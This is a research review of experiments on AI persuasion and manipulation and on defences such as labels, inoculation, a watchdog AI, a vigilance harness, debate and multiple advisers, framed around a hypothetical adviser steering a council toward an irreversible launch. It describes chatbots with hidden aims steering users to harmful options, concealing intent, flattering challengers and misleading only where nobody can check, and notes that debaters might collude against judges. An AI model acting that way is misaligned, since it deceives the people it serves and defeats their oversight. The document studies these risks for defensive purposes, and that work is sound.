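In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a ten-question quiz to test how often an AI leads people to a false conclusion. Experiments on political opinions can't show this because those opinions rarely have an agreed right answer. Each quiz question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for choosing the right one. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by succeeding, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random.

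People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. When Claude argued for the right answer they got 82 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for human persuaders. When it argued for the wrong one they got 55 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for humans. So Claude raised or lowered accuracy more than humans did, depending on its instructions. Even so, people accepted the wrong answer from Claude only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was clearly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

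Claude's lead also shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, on the fitted trend, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they complied with Claude 60 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent otherwise. Similar experiences with human persuaders made almost no difference.

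Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount an unreliable AI. This is encouraging, but the quiz made Claude's unreliability easy to notice, because Claude was wrong about half the time, on questions where people often already knew the answer. If an adviser misled the council only where nobody could check, its members would never see the errors that could teach them to discount its advice.

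Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied a situation closer to that of a trusted adviser with its own aims. They asked 233 people to imagine either making a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or facing an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some talked to a version instructed to help, and others to a version with hidden instructions saying it would earn 100 points for steering them to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and none for the good one.

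In the emotional cases, preferences shifted to a harmful option 42 per cent of the time with the manipulative version of the AI and 13 per cent with the helpful one. The corresponding figures for the financial cases are 61 and 28 per cent in the paper's results section, but 62 and 36 in its abstract. Giving the AI a list of established psychological tactics made no clear difference to these rates, so a hidden aim was enough to shift preferences.

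The trial was small and its stakes were imaginary. The products had no names or brands, so participants couldn't look them up or ask a friend who owned one. The helpful version's results are also concerning, because more than a quarter of financial preferences shifted to a harmful option even though the AI had no instruction to cause harm.

### Whether people notice

Most people in that trial described the manipulative assistants as helpful. Of those who discussed purchases with the basic manipulative version, 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those who talked to the version with the list of tactics. In the emotional cases, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have suspected one.

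*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Among people using a search engine that moved sponsored books up the list, 22 per cent chose one, compared with 61 per cent of people using a chatbot instructed to promote those books. Only 22 per cent of the chatbot users reported noticing any bias.

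Another version of the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. The share who noticed bias then fell to 15 per cent, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 41 per cent. Hiding its intent therefore reduced the chatbot's influence above chance by about half. If that trade-off holds more widely, an adviser that has to avoid suspicion would be less persuasive than one that can push openly.

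When the researchers warned people about the promotion in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. People may not have minded the promotion, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and buyers often accept a recommendation from a shop assistant who they know is paid to make it. Council members who learned that their adviser favoured a launch would have more reason to resist.

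#### Persuasion by quantity of facts

Both studies of political attitudes suggest that AI persuades largely by supplying many facts. In the contests with expert humans, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the AI limited to human length and speed made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

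This is good evidence but not proof. The limit changed the length of messages, the delay and the number of claims together. The restricted AI also needed about 12 claims to tie with coached debaters who, judging from the reported increase, made fewer than five. So each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, or something else about the debaters helped. Liu and colleagues explained part of Claude's advantage in the quiz differently, by its use of words that express total certainty, such as "absolutely". But in the contests with experts, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did.

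Even if AI persuades mainly through the quantity of its factual claims, people may still be unable to detect steering. They would notice 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, but an honest adviser might supply just as many. To detect steering, they would have to notice that some claims are false or that the adviser has left out the facts on the other side.

People were very poor at noticing falsehoods. In the contests with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether listeners noticed omissions, which are probably harder to spot than falsehoods because they leave no claim to check.

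The mechanism supports the claim that people cannot detect steering but weakens the conclusion that no safeguard can help. Limiting the length and speed of the adviser's replies works even if nobody detects the steering. It also gives people time to check individual claims, though none of these experiments measured whether they would use that time.

#### Getting people to act

Limiting information may be less effective at preventing harmful actions than at preventing changes of opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and support the organisations behind them. The conversations averaged seven minutes and, compared with a neutral conversation, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

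The second study compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not.

An adviser could therefore have a large effect on the council without converting any opponents, by getting hesitant supporters to vote yes. In the earlier voting example, an unsteered council launched about 2 per cent of the time. If the adviser raised each member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 70 per cent, roughly the effect in the second petition study, the council would launch about 25 per cent of the time. So an adviser wouldn't need superhuman powers to make a bad launch much more likely. Members would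 probably be harder to move on an irreversible launch than on a petition, though, so the real effect might be much smaller.

### How far the results reach

The experiments leave out much of what makes the council's adviser worrying, and these omissions don't all bias the results in the same way. Participants were paid to focus on an AI for several minutes, and few people would give a political campaign that much attention. This probably makes the measured effects larger than they would be in ordinary life, though a council that has chosen to consult an adviser is also attentive.

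The stakes were also low. A council deciding on an irreversible launch has much more reason to sleep on the decision or ask someone else than people risking a pound or a quiz bonus. But high stakes could also make the council's members depend more on the adviser, especially if they can't work through the evidence on their own.

Unlike the AI that turned the politician against her aide, none of the AI systems in these experiments controlled what people saw outside the conversation. Participants also didn't know their persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their AI's lead might not hold against people whom listeners already know and trust. Familiarity might likewise make an AI adviser more persuasive than the systems they tested.

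The experiments also provide little evidence about deeply held values. Most of the political topics were policies, on which many people have weak opinions. Among people who initially opposed a policy in the contests with experts, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. That is a striking result for a short conversation, but changing people's minds about a policy is very different from changing their idea of a good life.

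The results show only that AI was more persuasive than experts in written conversation. More than half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI, and Claude failed more often than it succeeded when it argued for wrong answers. The persuasiveness of systems available up to May 2026 therefore had limits, at least under these conditions.

No experiment has directly tested for strong advantage. A proper test would require leading people to false conclusions over several weeks on a matter they care about, and an ethics committee would probably refuse it. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, covers the same people over four weeks, but each person discussed one fixed topic, such as climate change or anxiety about maths.

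How dangerous a year of contact with an AI adviser would be depends heavily on whether the effects of separate conversations add up. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, as the AI's did after five to ten months, and these shifts added up, about 26 conversations would move a council member by 50 points. An adviser that talked to her every day could do that within a month. But later conversations may only repeat the same facts and renew a fading effect, in which case she might never move much further than the 13 points she moved after the first. The existing data fit both assumptions.

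## Experiments on making people harder to mislead

If the council can't make its adviser less persuasive, it could try to make its members harder to persuade. Most trials of such defences measure whether people change their minds less, but fewer measure whether they still accept good advice, which matters just as much to the council because it consults the adviser to learn something.

### Labels and warnings

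Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label disclosing this on 1,500 British adults. Each person had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated the policy before and after on a 100-point scale. People moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label on screen throughout.

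Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. But labels also seem to fail when the information is new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a policy argument written by GPT-4o. Only 31 per cent of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. About 95 per cent of those who saw an AI label believed the label, yet it made no significant difference to how much the argument changed their views.

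A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their views moved 6.3 points, about half as far as those of the other groups.

A more general warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two trials with 3,208 Americans. A short notice that developers or users can prompt an AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively, cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The AI wasn't very persuasive even without the notice, so the notice reduced the change by only about two to three and a half points on a 100-point scale.

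A warning barely helped the people choosing eBooks in the earlier experiment, perhaps because they had little reason to resist.

The council could not copy the more specific warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could disclose the chatbot's aim because they had written its instructions. If the adviser's preference for a launch came from its training, there might be no instruction to disclose. The council could still give a general warning, but members would see it almost every day for a year, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to such notices.

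### Practice, pauses and a second tool

Inoculation means showing people weakened examples of a persuasive technique so that they can resist the real thing. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it to teach people about AI. The paper describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos illustrating techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. Maertens and colleagues found in 2025 that the protection from text and video versions lasted about a month.

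Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared inoculation with other defences during live conversations. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of ten manipulative turns. On one turn, for example, it warmly recommended a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. There were five groups of 30 people:

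| Defence | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on five manipulative techniques | 60.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| Live warnings from a second AI | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

The second AI appeared as a cartoon dog that barked when it detected one of the five techniques, and people could dismiss its warning. The dog was the only defence that reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount, with the share who chose the worse hotel falling from 50 to 13 per cent. But the groups were too small to show that the dog worked better than the briefings.

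People in all five groups were poor at noticing manipulation. Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they always had a button for doing so. The dog changed what people chose without making them measurably better at spotting the tricks, so a safeguard may be useful even if it doesn't help people detect manipulation.

The dog's task was fairly easy, because it was looking for known techniques. Even so, about a third of its dismissible warnings came on turns where the script contained no manipulation. It also had access only to the conversation, so if the council's adviser described eight real charter studies, a tool like this could not detect that the other thirty-two existed.

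Making people stop and write a reply did not clearly help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three methods of forcing them to think first did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. These pauses were very short, though, and a long break might do much more, since most of the AI's influence in the contests with expert persuaders disappeared over several months.

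People may not take an optional break. Only about 1 per cent of customers cancel a purchase after receiving written notice of a cooling-off period, though many of the others may be happy with what they bought. A delay that the council set in advance would at least apply to members who felt no need for one.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People might also protect themselves by learning which advisers to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the first, 123 students each discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after every conversation. For the first four questions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

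On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 95 per cent of the students for whom it had been right every time before and 61 per cent of those for whom it had always been wrong. Each student had felt unsure about their fifth question, which probably raised both figures, but the gap between them shows that students had learned something from the AI's record.

People could learn whether to trust the AI only because somebody told them the right answers. In the paper's overall comparison, people with feedback accepted a helpful AI's answer 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong AI's answer 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, four conversations with the wrong AI did not teach people to distrust it. They accepted its answer 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the helpful AI.

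An AI's record of right answers also did not protect students from a later falsehood. In 24 cases in the first experiment, the AI argued for four right answers and then for a wrong one, and it persuaded students of the wrong one in 96 per cent of those cases. The sample is small, but this pattern resembles that of an adviser that tells the truth wherever people can check and misleads them elsewhere. Students also had trouble working out why an AI was unreliable. Those who had talked to the AI that was always wrong rated the correct explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers, about the same as the explanation that it was making mistakes.

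Knowing the subject helps somewhat. Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to sway when they were more confident in their original answer, and that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people started out very confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best. The council could appoint such people, but few of them will have a well-founded opinion on whether a charter can last a thousand years.

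### Moral advice

Feedback is least available on moral questions, where nobody can supply the correct answers. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how people respond to moral advice from AI. The studies used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

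In the first study, 189 British adults read advice that recommended either the selfish or the unselfish option. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Selfish advice led to answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed author made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced their answers.

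In the second study, 490 people used the adviser before it commented on the dilemma. Half of them got a useful version and the rest got a ridiculous one. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the ridiculous version told them to try interpretive dance and put three kinds of potted plants in the workspace. People rated this version far lower for quality and trustworthiness. Yet when both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about the dilemma, they influenced people about equally.

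In the third study, 663 people saw the AI recommend the selfish option with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The version without reasons, which restated the dilemma at similar length, moved people about as much as the version with good reasons. The absurd version, which claimed that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, pushed people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

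Other explanations are possible. The reasons for taking an extra $100 are obvious, so people may have supplied them themselves. Nobody saw the restated dilemma without a recommendation, so the study can't separate deference to the AI from the effect of being reminded about the higher price. Ignoring an adviser's past nonsense can also be sensible if its latest advice is good.

The results are still worrying for a council that uses an adviser to settle its values. Members might distrust the adviser, say so in a survey, and follow its recommendations anyway. Requiring it to give reasons would catch absurd arguments, but a capable adviser is unlikely to make those. However, the experiments involved small decisions about other people's laptops and cars, and council members would probably examine the reasons for a launch more carefully.

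### Asking the adviser to defend its answer

A suspicious member could question the adviser directly. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 staff at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI's analysis, it responded with more persuasion instead of reconsidering. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) gives more detail about 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

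The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to add statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. The logs show how the model responded to doubt, but don't measure how often it changed a consultant's mind.

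The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Newer models may respond differently. If the task had no correct answer, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its choice, and a business student might have done the same.

Even so, questioning the adviser is a weak check. An honest adviser will usually defend its conclusion, and one that is steering the council can do the same, so the council can't identify an honest adviser by a good defence any more than by a good record. An adviser that is steering the council could even admit a minor error to gain trust. Kate Kellogg and her fellow researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having a separate AI criticise the answer.

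### Resistance and discernment

Resistance means accepting less of what an adviser says, while discernment means accepting true claims more often than false ones. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 showed no sign of discernment on the fifth question. Across all the groups, the AI persuaded 76 per cent of them when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

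Suppose the council's adviser makes 100 claims to a member, 80 true and 20 false, and she can't check any of them. Invented acceptance rates show how differently two defences could work.

| Defence | True claims she accepts | False claims she accepts | False share of what she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 20% |
| A warning that halves all acceptance | 32 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 20% |
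| Training that improves discernment | 60 (75%) | 6 (30%) | 9% |

In a trial that counted only false claims, the warning would appear to work well, since it halved them. But she also believes 32 fewer true claims, and her beliefs are no more reliable than before. If one false belief does less harm than four true ones do good, she would be better off without the warning. If it does more, she would be better off ignoring the adviser completely. The warning is never the best of these three choices. A false belief about an irreversible launch could easily do more harm than four true ones do good, but this is a reason not to consult the adviser about the launch.

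Some tested defences seem to make people more resistant to persuasion without making them better at telling good persuasion from bad. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training made them less open to AI persuasion for both ethical and unethical purposes. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, but they left it to later work to test whether people who had seen it would still accept accurate information.

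*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. An AI used evidence to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. Their belief still fell by about 9 points. Perhaps warned people discount one-sided opinion more than they discount hard evidence, but that comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments on different topics. Even if it holds, a warning would be of limited help against the charter briefing, which consisted entirely of accurate evidence.

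Inoculation has the best evidence for improving discernment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that it helped people judge what was reliable without making them distrust everything. But in five studies they cite, with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation taught people to recognise the technique but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used news items and social media posts, not conversations with an AI that can change its approach.

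### Defences against a more capable adviser

None of these trials shows that a defence would keep working as advisers become more persuasive. If a warning always removed half of an adviser's effect, it would reduce a shift of 12 points to 6, but an adviser able to move people by 60 points would still move them by 30. Assuming that the warning would always remove half is also optimistic, because an adviser might adjust to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't adjust because it had no information about who had seen its instructions. The council's adviser would probably have information about the warning and could open by admitting that AI can be biased.

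Inoculation also has trouble with new techniques, because trainers can prepare people only for methods they know about, and an AI trained by reward might discover others. Feedback from an independent source is more reliable, because the adviser's eloquence doesn't change whether the source's answer is right. But feedback works only for questions that someone can settle in time.

AI could also help people resist misleading advice. An AI tutor could turn each newly discovered trick into practice conversations that mix honest and misleading advice, and tell members after every attempt which was which. This would give them the quick feedback that made people better judges of an adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and it would reward them for telling the two apart rather than for distrusting everything. Live monitoring tools should improve too. A better version of the dog could look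 up the eight charter studies and search for others on the same question, which is much easier than deciding whether to launch. If such tools improved as fast as persuasive advisers did, people might keep up with the advisers.

Members would probably need this help continually. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at telling true from false. A council that relied on a tutor or monitor every day would therefore have to worry about a second adviser. If the tutor also favoured a launch, it could leave the first adviser's methods out of the lessons, and the members would be unlikely to notice the omission.

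## Experiments with judges, rival advisers and untrusted advice

A council that suspects its adviser, tutor and monitor of sharing a bias could hire a rival adviser with the opposite aim and judge between them. Researchers have run many small versions of this arrangement, in which a judge has to choose between two answers, one of which is right. In a debate, two equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is false in half the sessions. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy with that of an unaided judge.

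If a single adviser always persuaded the judge, she would be right exactly half the time, because the adviser argues for the right answer half the time. A score near 50 per cent can therefore mean either that she believed everything or that she was guessing. In a debate only one side can win, so a judge who knows nothing about the subject scores above 50 per cent only if the truth is easier to argue for.

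### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early trials mostly used hard questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer these questions. Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their human debaters had read the text and could quote from it over several rounds, while the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser.

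Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People who judged these debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The accuracy of weaker AI judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument against structural safeguards.

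But these judges lacked a text, and the debaters could show them the relevant parts. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A rival adviser may therefore be good at producing the twenty charter studies that the first adviser left out, but much worse at helping the council work out what all forty studies imply about a settlement 800 years from now.

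### Debates about things people already believe

Council members will have opinions before they hear any debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already hold views, using contested factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 per cent among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 per cent among sceptics, even though sceptics had more errors to correct.

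In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of trials with 507 people and ten scientific topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Each person picked one of two specific statements, then picked again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although they became more confident.

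This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so its members would have improved by almost nine points if they had tossed a coin for their second answer. The percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, and groups of that size could easily finish nine points apart by chance. The result looks firmer when Carro and colleagues add people who read a debate before a group discussion. Accuracy after the debate is then 61.3 per cent, though almost four judges in ten still chose the false statement.

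People who were at least 85 per cent confident after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, although only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. When the researchers combined the individual answers of small groups, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. The council's twelve members might therefore do better to write down their verdicts as soon as a debate ends and count those, before anyone makes a speech.

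### How judges fare as the gap in ability widens

Researchers study how judges cope with more capable advisers by pairing weak AI judges with stronger AI debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave models two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for success as debaters and one for accuracy as judges. On one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at fooling a judge. This would be expected if each debater faces an equally capable opponent who can expose its mistakes. The result is encouraging for the council, provided its second adviser is about as capable as its first.

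The same work estimates how well people could use trusted systems to check stronger ones, which would then check stronger ones still. Oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time when the stronger system was 400 Elo points ahead in general ability. A chess player with that lead would be expected to score about ten points out of eleven. The success rate fell further for stronger systems. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but warn that advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge.

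A gap in ability between adviser and judge can help as well as hurt, since a judge has nothing to learn from an adviser who knows no more than she does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when the gap helps. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column of the table below shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight.

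| Debaters | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first two pairs worked on visual logic puzzles and the others on programming problems. The third and fourth pairs had almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, yet the critic helped one judge a lot and the other hardly at all. Judges made clear gains only in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a clear gain, judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its disagreement as evidence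 in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs, but a council could test for both conditions before relying on a rival adviser.

Where the critic helped, judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. For an irreversible launch, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

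More rounds did matter in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debates to train models. With a weaker AI judge, adding a rebuttal brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to the level it reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The weakest judges may need a less adversarial method than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and presented what they could agree on. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by about 3 per cent. A council should be careful with this method because it asks rival advisers to reach agreement. If both favour a launch, they can use the process to make their joint recommendation look legitimate.

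### Advice that may be malicious

The judge in these debates knows that one side must be wrong, but people who consult a single adviser usually don't know whether it is trying to help them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gave AI players advice from GPT-5, which knew the best option and was told either to recommend it or to argue the player out of it in a sentence or two.

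One of their tests used ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Six models solved an average of 66.7 per cent of the puzzles without advice. Good advice raised this by 18 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 20. The malicious adviser might, for example, suggest pushing a box against a wall to "keep traffic smooth". Malicious advice did not lower the scores of two of the six models. Warning the models that a recommendation could be helpful or manipulative improved their results under malicious advice.

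The effects were larger in three more practical tasks: finding a safe download, choosing among online sales listings and deciding which change to accept into a piece of software. Malicious advice misled even models that could do the task on their own. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash both found the safe download every time without advice, but only 25 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively, with malicious advice.

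The players could often recognise bad advice when asked about it separately. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's choices at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. But they didn't make this assessment when deciding what to do, much like the AI judges that stopped checking once a critic had spoken.

Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", which keeps the adviser's arguments out of the decision. One query extracts only the recommended action from the advice. A second rates that action without access to the arguments for it. A third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then weighs the recommendation against the independent choice, giving the adviser more influence if its past recommendations were rated highly.

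The table gives average success on the three practical tasks. Consulting the adviser beats working alone only if the probability that it is helpful exceeds the figure in the last column, which is calculated from these averages.

| Arrangement | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Chance of a helpful adviser needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% | – |
| Adviser, no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% | 67% |
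| Adviser and a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 84% |
| Adviser and the harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 61% |

The warning made malicious advice less harmful, but it removed so much of the benefit of good advice that a player would need more confidence in the adviser to justify listening than without the warning. With the harness, players did about as well as they would have done alone, whoever was advising them. That helps a player who can't avoid hearing advice, but it does little for a council that consults an adviser because its own judgment isn't good enough. If an adviser is as likely to be malicious as helpful, players do better alone than with any of the three ways of listening to it.

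The harness also depends on an independent estimate of how good each recommended action is. In Sokoban, where the players were worse at spotting bad moves, the simple warning worked better. The council could copy the harness by having a clerk pass on the adviser's recommendations without its reasons, but the members would then have to rate a charter for a thousand-year settlement on their own.

### What AI judges reveal about human ones

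Many of these results come from AI judges, which are cheap enough to make tens of thousands of decisions and vary widely in ability. They are therefore useful for testing whether a procedure can get the right information to a weaker judge at all, and for finding ways it fails.

AI judges are a poor guide to how much a procedure would help people. Carro and colleagues had AI models judge the same kinds of debates as their human participants. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so they had little to gain. To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers told models to hold a false belief but revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A model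 that keeps the false belief may only be following the first instruction.

An AI judge can also match people's average score without judging as they do. In the COVID-19 experiments, people were right 70.1 per cent of the time and ordinary AI judges 69.8 per cent, but AI judges playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5 per cent. That higher score is useful if AI judges will do the judging, but if they are standing in for people, the gap of eight points means that they are not imitating them accurately. The AI judges in these trials also had no year-long history with an adviser, no attachment to it and no reputation that depended on an earlier vote.

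### Several advisers that fail together

A council could consult several advisers from different companies and act only when they agree. How much safety this adds depends on whether the advisers go wrong for separate reasons.

Suppose each of three advisers has a 10 per cent chance of misleading the council about the launch. If these chances are independent, all three mislead it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that half of each adviser's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in training data that all three companies used. The shared cause is present 5 per cent of the time, and whenever it is present, all three mislead the council. The rest of the time, each adviser misleads the council independently with a probability of about 5.3 per cent, which keeps each adviser's total risk at 10 per cent. The chance that all three mislead the council is then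 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5 per cent, which is about fifty times as high as when the risks were independent. Hiring a hundred more advisers with the same weakness would not reduce it below 5 per cent.

Real models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. If that continues, the most accurate advisers will also be the least independent of one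 another.

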